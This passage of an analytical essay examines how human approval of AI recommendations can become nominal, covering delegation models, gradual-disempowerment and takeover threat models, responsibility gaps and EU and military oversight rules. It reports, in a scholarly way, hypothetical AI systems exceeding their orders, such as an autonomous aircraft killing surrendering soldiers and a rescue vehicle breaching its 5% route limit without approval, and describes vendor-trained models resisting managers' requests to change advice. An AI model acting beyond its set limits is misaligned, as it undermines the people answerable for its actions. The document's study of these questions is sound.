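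They suggest that the boss might deliberately use a less reliable AI than she could have, or one biased towards options the human dislikes, so that the human works harder to avoid them. A procurement officer would probably struggle to justify that choice.

*AI as Strategist*, a later model by Joshua Gans, comes closer to the officer's position. It assumes that AI does best in data-rich areas and lacks credibility where a decision depends on judgement. AI then needs the least formal authority where its analysis is strongest, presumably because people follow convincing advice without an order. An army could promise never to give software the right to decide, and its officers might still follow the software wherever it performs well.

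Companies face a further problem because the approver often depends on the person whose work she is meant to judge. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, study a chief executive who can ask the board for help with a difficult deal. Asking reveals that the chief executive couldn't solve the problem alone, which makes dismissal more likely. An AI adviser is private and costs almost nothing, so the chief executive turns to the board less often. To encourage the chief executive to share information again, shareholders in the model choose a friendlier board that monitors less.

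Ferreira and Li find that monitoring falls whether the AI solves problems by itself or makes the chief executive better at solving them, but only the first ability reduces the company's value. Giving the directors AI as well softens the effect, and would reverse it only if the technology improved their abilities more than the chief executive's. These findings are theoretical and don't draw on records of actual board meetings. If they are right, they complicate the oversight duty, because directors answer for ignoring warnings, and a chief executive who consults software first gives them fewer warnings.

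### Shortlists, defaults and lost practice

In these models, an approver who checks carefully can choose any option, but real approvers usually see only a shortlist. A commander can remove a target from the draft list, but cannot easily ask about a place the software ranked eight-hundredth and the staff never presented. Because the shortlist limits what checking can achieve, it makes checking less worthwhile. Suppose the best option on the list is worth 0.92 to the approver and the best option overall is worth 1. With the better adviser from the first example, the gain from checking falls from 0.145 to 0.065, and the sensible checking rate falls from 7% to about 3%.

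*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to this problem. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. Part of that authority may belong to the company that sold the system. The vendor trains the model towards values such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment. Customers can change the instructions they give the model, but usually not its training. Park uses the term "stacked delegation" for a manager delegating judgement to a system whose limits another company has set.

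Park tested how firmly these limits hold, using 20 business scenarios with two choices each. A manager might reasonably want a different recommendation in a crisis than in ordinary times, so Park varied the circumstances and checked whether the model's answer changed. Alignment training made Meta's open model Llama much less able to adapt its answers. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so. In a separate ranking task, the training also changed which stakeholders the model ranked first.

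Some of this rigidity is useful, because a model that changed its advice under any pressure would be easier to talk into something harmful. Park accepts that the same limits cause both the rigidity and the protection. The scenarios were also artificial, but they suggest that a manager who asks the system to reconsider may get the vendor's priorities again. By Park's measure, reversing a recommendation the model gives 99% of the time takes about three times as large a shift as reversing one it gives 90% of the time.

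Office rules can add to the software's influence. If a recommendation takes effect unless somebody objects by noon, it can pass without the approver having looked at it. Even where a signature is necessary, a company may require written reasons only from people who depart from the recommendation. An approver who has found a slightly better option may then sign anyway, because the improvement doesn't justify the paperwork. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest as a question for research that machine outputs can gain authority through such rules and through delegation. Measuring how closely real approvers follow AI recommendations requires experiments.

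Approvers can also lose the ability to check the system's work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) imagines a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and writes none. The lawyer may become worse at noticing when the other side has deliberately left out a clause. Checking then takes more effort, which raises *c* in the model. If *c* doubles from 2 to 4, the approver with the better adviser checks under 4% of cases instead of 7%. She then gets even less practice, and *c* may rise again. A firm could counter this by having its lawyers draft some contracts themselves, but that would cost money every month and help only when the software made a mistake.

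### Competition and gradual disempowerment

A single bank or headquarters could decide to accept that trade-off. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that competition would make it hard to keep doing so. In their scenario, people lose influence gradually, through decisions that each look reasonable, and no AI needs to plot anything. They contrast this with the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a powerful system suddenly seizes control.

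Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because voters and customers exert some deliberate control, and partly because institutions need people to do the work and the thinking, and so have to keep them reasonably content and capable. AI could remove this dependence, which they think we underestimate because we have never seen a society without it. A firm that kept people reviewing every decision would be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and a state that did so might fall behind other states. As people did less of the work, employers would invest less in their skills, which would make the next transfer to AI easier to justify.

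Changes in the economy, culture and government could then speed one another up. For example, companies that gained from automation could press for looser rules, and exposure to AI-made culture could make people more comfortable handing over decisions. Eventually, politicians might still pass the laws while AI systems advised on them, drafted them and carried them out. Humans would "nominally maintain sovereignty", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, which would put them in the same position as the approver with the 7% checking rate, but at the scale of a whole country.

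*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea to armed forces, where the pressure to keep up with an enemy is stronger than most commercial pressure. It concedes that the losses of control would be so small that armies might not notice them before they had given up authority, and that researchers still lack a formal definition of such losses. Without one, it is difficult to tell an army that is losing control from one that is using good tools.

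*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar spiral in government. Officials come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more, people lose the capacity to judge, and eventually nobody can contest the result. Each step is believable, but the scenario is set around 2049, and a series of believable steps can still be unlikely as a whole. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds the more modest claim that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. An office where AI drafts and a person signs is already such a team. These teams could win on speed and cost even if their output drifted away from what people value.

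### Would the people at the top lose control too?

Tom Davidson gave the most detailed reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that most people could lose influence, but doubts that everyone would. Presidents and the heads of AI companies would see what was happening, would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and would be few enough to make a deal. Unless the AI was misaligned, meaning it pursued aims its owners did not want, he argues that people with formal power over a state would keep it. He thinks a small group is more likely to end up with far too much power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

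Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an AI that did what they wanted better than they could might increase their control over events. Nobody wants a ten-year-old to make the big decisions just to keep a human in charge. He adds that if the process is gradual, people will have time to understand it and respond.

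In a comment under the post, which he called a "very rough response", Kulveit asked why formal power would keep turning into real power. He gave the example of Britain, where a great deal is still done in the King's name. The British tax office descends from bodies that collected customs in the thirteenth century, when the monarch had a large say in the taxes and could spend the money. The monarch no longer has either power. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution rather than its nominal head.

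Another commenter in the same thread pointed out that English kings lost power through open conflict, not gradual drift. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, and James II tried again and was deposed. Later monarchs gave up their remaining powers with these examples in mind. The objection is fair. Kings knew they were losing power and fought over it, so their history is weak evidence for a loss that nobody notices.

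In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects more broadly that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. People in them slide towards catastrophe without organising, protesting or going to court. Historically, societies have argued about new technologies and changed course, and Jedlička expects fierce conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive. The American senators who questioned the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons in 2026 acted more as Jedlička expects than as the gradual scenarios describe.

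These objections make a total loss of human control by this route look unlikely, but they give much less reason to think that the approver keeps real authority. Davidson's argument depends on people who can change what the AI is for, which neither the duty officer at 2.47 nor a manager whose employer bought a system from a vendor can do. A scandal can provoke public resistance, but an approver who checks 7% of cases may produce nothing visible for a long time. Real authority can therefore pass from the people who sign to other people, perhaps including the senior leaders who chose the system, the engineers who set its thresholds, and the vendor.

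*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also points out that delegation does not prove a loss of control. People may still have effective decision rights, a way to replace the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement. This suggests a practical test for an army or a company, which is whether it could switch the software off next month and still do the work. A headquarters that could do so has delegated its decisions and can take them back, but one that no longer has the analysts cannot readily do that, even if its regulations still place a commander in charge.

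If real authority has moved, moving responsibility with it seems fair. Aghion and Tirole noted in 1997 that a growing number of lawyers wanted liability to reflect real authority, so that a parent company with few subsidiaries would be more liable for each one's actions than a parent with many. Such a rule would be a relief to an officer who approves fifty targets in a night, but it would also reward any organisation that gave its officers more targets than they could check.

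## The view that no one, or the wrong person, ends up answerable

Making people liable in proportion to their real authority works only if somebody has that authority. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when machines learn, sometimes nobody has it. The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person had enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries instead that the wrong people get blamed. In two famous accidents she studied, the press quickly blamed the people closest to the controls.

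### Blame without knowledge or control

Matthias's argument has three steps:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to prevent it.
2. For some harms that AI causes, nobody had both.
3. So nobody deserves blame for those harms.

The third step follows from the first two, so a critic must either reject one of those two or accept the conclusion and deny that it matters.

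This problem rarely comes up with ordinary machines. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias thinks control passes from the manufacturer to the user when the user knows what to expect, either from operating instructions or, in the case of a candle, from common knowledge.

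A lift in an office tower might learn from the building's traffic and leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a missed meeting that costs the company a lot of money. The building's owner did not write the software, and the manufacturer could not predict what the lift would learn from these passengers. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so this one may not be a defect. The manufacturer might know that 97% of its lifts run close to their best, but Matthias replies that a statistic does not settle who is responsible for a particular failure. A commander who knows only that 94% of a model's recommendations are right has the same difficulty.

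The second step is weaker than the example suggests. Matthias concedes in a note that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings. An owner who read such warnings would have chosen to install it anyway. Many current systems also do not learn while in use. The supplier keeps the trained model fixed until the next version, so the customer can test it. But nobody can work out from a neural network's internal numbers how it will treat every case, so testing will miss some errors.

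### The programmer, the commander and the machine

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who should stand trial if an autonomous aircraft bombed a column of enemy soldiers who had laid down their weapons. In his example nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft's AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

The programmers might be guilty if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. A system that learns from experience will also make choices its programmers didn't predict or encourage. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

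Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He thinks it becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander would be blamed for a decision the weapon made.

The machine is the last candidate for blame, and Sparrow considers docking its wages, restraining it or destroying it. He argues that none of these would count as punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that moved us to sympathy, and he doubts that any machine ever will.

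Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to change its moral and legal rules. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons. He argued that in a just war somebody must be able to take responsibility for each death, because an army owes this to its enemies and their relatives. He compared the weapons to child soldiers, who can choose whom to shoot but are too young to blame, and whose commanders do not fully control them.

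Sparrow's case against blaming the commander depends on the machine acting for its own reasons. He admits he cannot say exactly where mere unpredictability ends and that kind of autonomy begins. A targeting model that mistakes a clinic for a depot has made an error, so it is more like the artillery shell than the aircraft in his story.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible, but they propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance. This "blank check", as they call it, would give relatives of the dead someone to question, and it might make a general think harder before deploying an autonomous weapon. But volunteering does not make a person deserve blame for a death they could not have prevented, so the proposal is better at providing accountability than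 at justifying blame.

### When a person approves each recommendation

Matthias and Sparrow wrote mainly about machines that act alone. When a person can refuse a machine's recommendation, that person controls whether it takes effect, so the argument that no one is answerable has to rest on the approver's lack of knowledge.

Matthias and Sparrow both anticipated the case in which a human makes the decision using a machine's output. The solution Matthias calls trivial is to have a human expert verify the output and take responsibility for it. He thinks this will often fail, because people build such machines for places where no expert is available, and because nobody can properly supervise a machine that works too fast or has better information. Sparrow thought human approval would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. But he also described a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to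 mark other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire and knows little beyond what the display shows.

Campaigners now make the same point about targeting software. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the opacity of these systems and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even against other evidence, together erode a decision-maker's ability to apply the law. Richard Moyes, head of the campaign group Article 36, told the news site Invezz that human decisions stop being meaningful if commanders do not know where the information on their screens came from or how recent it is (*Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question*, 2026).

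Ignorance excuses only some people, though. Sparrow's pilot may not know that the other aircraft is friendly, but surely knows that the display can be wrong. We also blame people for failing to find things out. The first step of the argument is therefore plausible only if "knew" includes "could reasonably have found out", which makes the second step harder to establish. An approver with ninety seconds probably could not have found out much, but an officer who spent months choosing the system might have.

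Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that a commander who has enough knowledge and training and deliberately deploys an unpredictable system can deserve the blame if it unlawfully kills civilians. They say the same of a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, a paper on military targeting, trace the weakness of human oversight partly to incentives and political resistance to accountability. If they are right, whoever set the incentives had some control.

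A true gap in blame therefore exists only if everyone from the supplier to the approver took reasonable care and the error still got through. This is probably uncommon, but it is more likely with a new kind of system, because nobody has yet settled how much testing is reasonable.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps. They also point out that the problem is older than learning machines. In large bureaucracies and companies, so many people can each contribute a little to a harm that it is hard to blame any of them. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

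Their first gap, in culpability, is the one Matthias had in mind. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) gives a possible military example. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and they had no link to it in flight. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators had chosen a category of target rather than a particular victim, and that international criminal law would be hard to apply because it requires intent.

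The next two gaps concern explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate the gap in moral accountability with a doctor who cannot tell a patient how diagnostic software reached its conclusion. A bank manager using an opaque credit model has the same problem. The gap in public accountability concerns only the duty of public bodies to justify themselves to citizens. The fourth gap, in active responsibility, arises before anything goes wrong, when people do not see a duty to prevent harm or lack the skill or will to carry it out.

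| Gap | Military example | Corporate example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody deserves blame for the harm | Operators launch a drone at a petrol station, lose contact with it, and it kills people they never saw | A self-driving car crashes after its maker, software suppliers and driver each did something that seemed reasonable |
| Moral accountability: people cannot explain their own decisions | A commander cannot say where the information behind a target came from | A bank manager cannot tell a customer why the model turned down a loan |
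| Public accountability: citizens cannot get an explanation | The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy leaves some initiatives to classified annexes | Contractors cannot or will not explain errors in the welfare software they run for US states |
| Active responsibility: people do not see or cannot meet their duty to prevent harm | Soldiers know the law but lack the training to use a new weapon lawfully, or cannot resist pressure from superiors | A manager at an IT company sincerely believes that limiting a product's harms is not part of the job |

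The drone case is a doubtful example of a gap in blame. Anyone who sends an explosive drone to a petrol station, knowing that nobody can watch it or call it back, can foresee that people may be nearby. The case is better evidence of a gap in criminal law, since a person can be reckless enough to deserve blame without having the intent a prosecutor must prove.

Only the first row of the table is about blame. An officer who did nothing wrong can still owe a family an explanation. If an army cannot say why its software selected a house, it has failed to provide that explanation, whether or not anyone deserves punishment. Better explanations would not necessarily identify someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that experts may be able to reconstruct a complex system's behaviour only afterwards and with plenty of time, which does not show that anyone could have predicted it.

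### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can have a similar function, absorbing the blame while the technology and the people behind it keep their reputation.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The backup supply could not replace it because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed that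 they were closed.

The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but it too wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. The plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

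Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 on its way from Brazil to France. The autopilot disconnected, which left two fairly junior pilots in control without the protections that normally prevent a stall. One of them pulled the nose up, the opposite of what the situation required. When the nose rose too far, the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

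French investigators listed several causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the pilots' training. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the sensor problem and begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet done so on this plane. Elish adds that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

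Elish also discusses the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. In this case the technicians were not blamed. They had no way of seeing the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after nearly two years, by which time investigators had blamed the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are most exposed to blame after a sudden, heavily publicised accident. An airstrike that kills civilians often fits that description.

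Elish's evidence is limited to a few accidents, which she studied chiefly through American press coverage, and she wrote about public perceptions rather than legal liability. She accepts that the staff at Three Mile Island made the accident worse and that the pilots had enough time and information to recover. Her evidence therefore shows that the operators received a larger share of the blame than their control over events could justify, not that they were innocent. They were also handling emergencies, whereas most approvers are doing routine work.

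Elish's diagnosis is partly compatible with Matthias's. As an MIT Technology Review article on her work put it, who deserves the blame and who gets it are separate questions. Nobody may deserve the blame for a strike, and the approving officer may get it anyway. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, following the philosopher John Danaher, suggest that a responsibility gap may even increase people's desire for a scapegoat. But on Elish's account the responsible people exist, and attention has settled on someone else. In both of her main cases, designers, managers or regulators had at least as much control as the operators.

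### Replies to the gap

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He argues that people can be morally responsible because they are in command, even if they do not determine everything their subordinates or weapons do. His argument is persuasive about the July drone, since its operators decided whether to launch it. It helps less with an officer who approves a decision, because nobody disputes that the officer could have refused, and the argument does not show that the officer had any reason to.

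Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices, such as asking for reasons, criticising and correcting, and thinks people can extend some of these to machines. An engineer can correct a model that recommends bad targets, but a bereaved family may reasonably want more than that.

Another reply is that people can share responsibility without diluting it. If two men push a car off a cliff together, each is fully to blame for the wreck. This is harder to see when software and a large staff are involved. Suppose five people each have an independent chance to notice that a supposed depot is really a clinic, and each would notice 30% of the time if they looked properly. If all five look, the mistake gets through about 17% of the time (0.7^5). If one doesn't look, it gets through 24% of the time, and if nobody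 looks, it always gets through. Each of the five can truthfully say that, had the others looked, their own neglect would have raised the risk by only 7 percentage points, but together their neglect raised it by 83.

All five failed in a duty, and none can use the other four as an excuse. This reasoning seems right, and it resolves many supposed accountability gaps in which several people were each a little careless. It does not help if all five checked properly and still missed the mistake. Courts may also find it awkward to apply because, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe, rules based on individual fault suit one large wrong better than many small ones.

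Some philosophers accept the gap but deny that it is always bad. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society tolerates this, and Simpson and Müller would accept the same from AI if the technology lowered the total risk, kept the risk to each person as small as possible, and failed as rarely as engineers could manage. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people still disagree about which precautions are reasonable for AI. They also worry that if engineers set the acceptable failure rate, they will tend to conclude that they did all they could.

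Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) defends some responsibility gaps. He argues that some decisions are tragic because no option satisfies every moral demand and whoever chooses has to live with the result. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it faces such a choice. Handing the choice to another person only moves the burden, but handing it to a machine might reduce it, if society accepts that nobody will be to blame for the outcome.

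A commander who weighs civilian lives against a military advantage may face a tragic choice. But Sparrow thinks this is the choice for which an army most owes its victims a responsible person. A commander who feels no burden may also order more strikes. Danaher's argument also does not cover simple mistakes. A commander who bombs a clinic because the software labelled it a depot faces no dilemma, since he does not know the building is a clinic.

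### Violations that investigators cannot trace

Vincent Boulanin, who directs research on AI governance at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, holds that the law still applies to autonomous weapons. He told Invezz in 2026 that states have agreed in UN talks that humans must retain responsibility for these weapons, because machines cannot answer for violations. He worries that investigators will find it hard to trace a violation to a person.

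He gives four reasons. States have not settled how some rules of the law of war apply to these weapons. The unpredictability of AI adds to older disputes about when a state or a person is responsible. Many people help to develop and use each system. The opacity of AI makes particular incidents hard to investigate. Digital logs could help in theory, but he cautions that nobody yet understands well how this would work in practice.

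Boulanin was talking about autonomous weapons. With decision-support software, the approver's name is usually on the form, so investigators can start with that person. But they may not be able to establish what was on the approver's screen, how old the data was, or who set the threshold for a recommendation.

Boulanin and Matthias both predict harms for which nobody is held accountable, but Boulanin thinks somebody may well be guilty and that better records could help to identify them. Records would not help if, as Matthias argues, nobody was at fault. The political theorist Elke Schwarz would find even good records insufficient. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she complains that the debate has focused on making systems comply with the law, although not everything lawful is ethical.

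### What each side would have to show

Suppose an army bombs a clinic that its software had listed as a depot, and punishes only the officer who approved the strike. Anyone who claims a responsibility gap has to show that everyone in the chain, from the supplier to the officer, took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the mistake. One untested update or ignored complaint would defeat the claim.

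Anyone applying Elish's argument has to compare what the officer could see and change with what others could, and show that someone with at least as much control escaped blame. The officer's punishment alone proves little, because the officer may have ignored a clear warning.

Those who deny the gap need to name somebody and say what that person should have done differently and what reason he or she had at the time to do it. Insisting that somebody in a large organisation must have been at fault is not enough. Danaher's defence would apply only if the commander had faced a real dilemma. To support Boulanin, an investigator would need to find evidence that someone broke the law and identify the missing record that prevents a prosecutor from saying who.

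Most of these claims depend on which version of the software was running, what it displayed, how long the officer had to decide, and who had already reported that it confused clinics with depots.

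## The view that human approval can be made real, or moved to an earlier stage

An army could gather much of this evidence before a strike rather than after it. It could show the officer how old the data is, along with any earlier complaints about clinics, and allow time to read the folder. People who hold this view think an empty approval is a fault in how an organisation designs its work, and that the organisation can fix it. Some want to strengthen the approval step itself. Others think that step will often be too short whatever anyone does, so they want people to exercise their judgment before the operation begins.

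### Tracking and tracing

Armies have commonly tried to preserve control by keeping an operator "in the kill chain". According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, critics found this too loose because the operator may know too little, have too little time, and be inclined to accept whatever the system presents. They asked for "meaningful human control" instead, but the phrase became popular before anyone had a detailed theory of it.

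*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for such control, adapted from a theory of free will. According to that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

The condition called tracking requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. If a clinic has moved into the depot, that is a reason not to bomb it, and the system satisfies tracking only if the clinic's arrival would change what happens. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* points out that engineers usually think of control as a causal link, such as a steering wheel. An officer with a veto has a link of that kind. But if news of the clinic reaches neither the software nor the officer, the strike goes ahead as it would have without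 the clinic, even though the officer could have vetoed it.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designed or uses the system understand what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Responsibility can rest on an earlier decision. A driver too drunk to steer is still responsible for a crash because they chose to drink, and responsibility for a bad strike may likewise lead back to whoever chose the software.

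Neither condition requires a person to approve each target. An air-defence battery that fires by itself could meet both if it reliably held fire when an airliner appeared and its commander understood how it distinguished airliners from missiles. Human approval also doesn't guarantee that either condition is met, since the officer on duty at 2.47 might approve every target without meeting them.

*Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of doctors' attitudes to decision-support software, observes that designers who want to apply tracking must first decide whose reasons count. A commander may have a reason to destroy the depot tonight, while the people living beside it have a reason to want another day of surveillance. The two conditions do not determine which reason takes priority. Tracing also has a loophole, since one well-informed engineer could be enough to satisfy it, even if the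 officer with the formal authority to sign understands nothing about the system.

### What Article 14 requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act puts a version of this idea into law. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, including software that scores people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
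- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. For software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

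These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for credit scoring, hiring and similar uses, but Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 and left the human-oversight duties unchanged. The deadline for high-risk AI inside regulated products is August 2028. Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time.

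The Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so it will protect the loan applicant but not the people near the depot. Even for the loan applicant, Article 14 sets no minimum review time. A bank could provide training, a manual and an override button, and still give each reviewer 200 applications in an eight-hour day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. A court might decide that such a reviewer lacked the "support" that Article 26 requires, but the Act's wording leaves this unclear.

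### Four properties for military systems

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, make a similar proposal for armies. They call the phrase "human in the loop" "too thin" and want the system's design to protect human authority, so that that authority does not depend on an operator being careful under pressure.

| Property | What it requires | How it could still fail |
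|---|---|---|
| Contestability | Authorised staff can reject or override an output without disrupting the rest of the work | Rejecting a target is easy, but nobody has time to find out whether to |
| Traceability | Staff can see the model, its version, the origin of the data and the rules that shaped the output | The age of the data is on the screen, but nobody has to look at it |
| Escalation | Ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to more senior reviewers | The software is confidently wrong, so the case does not seem ambiguous |
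| No self-execution | An output cannot by itself set off an attack or another serious action | One hurried click is enough |

Traceability would probably have helped the officer at 2.47 most, because it supplies the facts that officer had to ask for. Contestability makes refusing easier, partly by reducing the paperwork. Escalation works better when it is triggered by the possible harm rather than the software's uncertainty. For example, a rule that sends every target within 200 metres of a school to a senior reviewer applies however confident the software is, but it requires somebody to know where the schools are.

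Wei and Shu would place the rules, logs and final authorisation in state-owned software and treat commercial models as replaceable parts. Their argument is conceptual, without experiments, and they withhold the inner workings of their framework as trade secrets. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), by researchers at the US National Defense University, similarly recommends compulsory human checkpoints when a decision crosses a set threshold, outputs that people can understand, and decision logs that auditors can inspect.

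Proper review may take fewer people than it seems. Spending 15 minutes on each of 1,000 targets in a day would take 250 hours, or about 32 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. A large army can find that many people, but it is harder to give them anything to check against other than the same outdated folder. Some targets will also move before the 15 minutes are up. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, suggests asking whether the faster tempo is necessary, and quotes the researcher Zena Assaad on a "fabricated fear of falling behind".

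### Command instead of control

Assaad is also one of the researchers who think armies should stop aiming for control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that meaningful human control assumes a supervisor who can watch a machine and step in at any moment. Such supervision wastes the machine's speed and requires a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam. The paper proposes treating machines more like junior officers. Under mission command, which NATO and many Western armies say they follow, a superior states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve the result. Meaningful human command extends this to machines that act within a human commander's stated intent.

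They illustrate it with an invented battle. A soldier lies unconscious beside a burning vehicle, and enemy missiles keep aircraft away. The commander puts the casualty on an uncrewed ground vehicle, explains the mission aloud, and picks one of three routes the vehicle offers. The vehicle must put concealment before speed and report back if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey. Dust slows it down, which adds 2–3%, so it carries on. Then a fallen tree requires a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, gets no signal, and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message partway through and approves.

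Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a good subordinate would show. But the 5% limit did not hold the first time it mattered, and the approval came too late for a refusal to change much. A lieutenant who exceeded an order could explain it to a superior and take the consequences, whereas here the commander would have to answer for the limit and for what the vehicle should do if it lost contact. Kate Devitt, who introduced the term in 2023, proposed a tighter approach in which commanders write "advance control directives" that fix what a machine may do in a range of foreseeable situations. She modelled these on the instructions patients leave for their medical care.

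Hepworth and colleagues also argue that there is no responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment. Matthias would accept that this chain exists but ask whether anyone in it had enough knowledge and control to deserve blame.

They say their approach extends to all military AI, but the rescue vehicle carries out an order, while a decision-support system proposes one. To command such a system in advance, an officer would have to specify what it may propose, for example by excluding some kinds of building or any target whose data is more than a month old. An American commander could include such limits in the criteria set at the start of the targeting process. Annett and Giordano count authority over a system's design as real involvement, but warn that people then lose the chance to deliberate when the action is taken.

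### Two American operations against Iran

In *The Hour That Worked* (2026), a commentary published by the London defence institute RUSI, Burak Oktenli uses a recent American attack to argue for exercising judgment early. On the night of 21 June 2025, seven American B-2 bombers flew from Missouri to Iran. Over about 25 minutes they dropped 14 bombs of 30,000 pounds each on the nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Planners, rather than the lead pilot, had decided beforehand whether to attack Fordow, which weapon to use and how many to drop. Engineers had spent years developing and testing the bomb for deeply buried targets.

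The crews had a script, so Oktenli distinguishes this from delegation in the usual military sense, in which a commander on the spot gets discretion within set rules. The case interests him because people made the hard choices when they had time and information.

In the February 2026 campaign, by contrast, AI tools turned "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds", according to its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper. On the first day, an American missile hit a school in Minab, and preliminary findings pointed to outdated targeting data. Oktenli argues that the faster process removed the time when someone would have checked whether the data was still correct.

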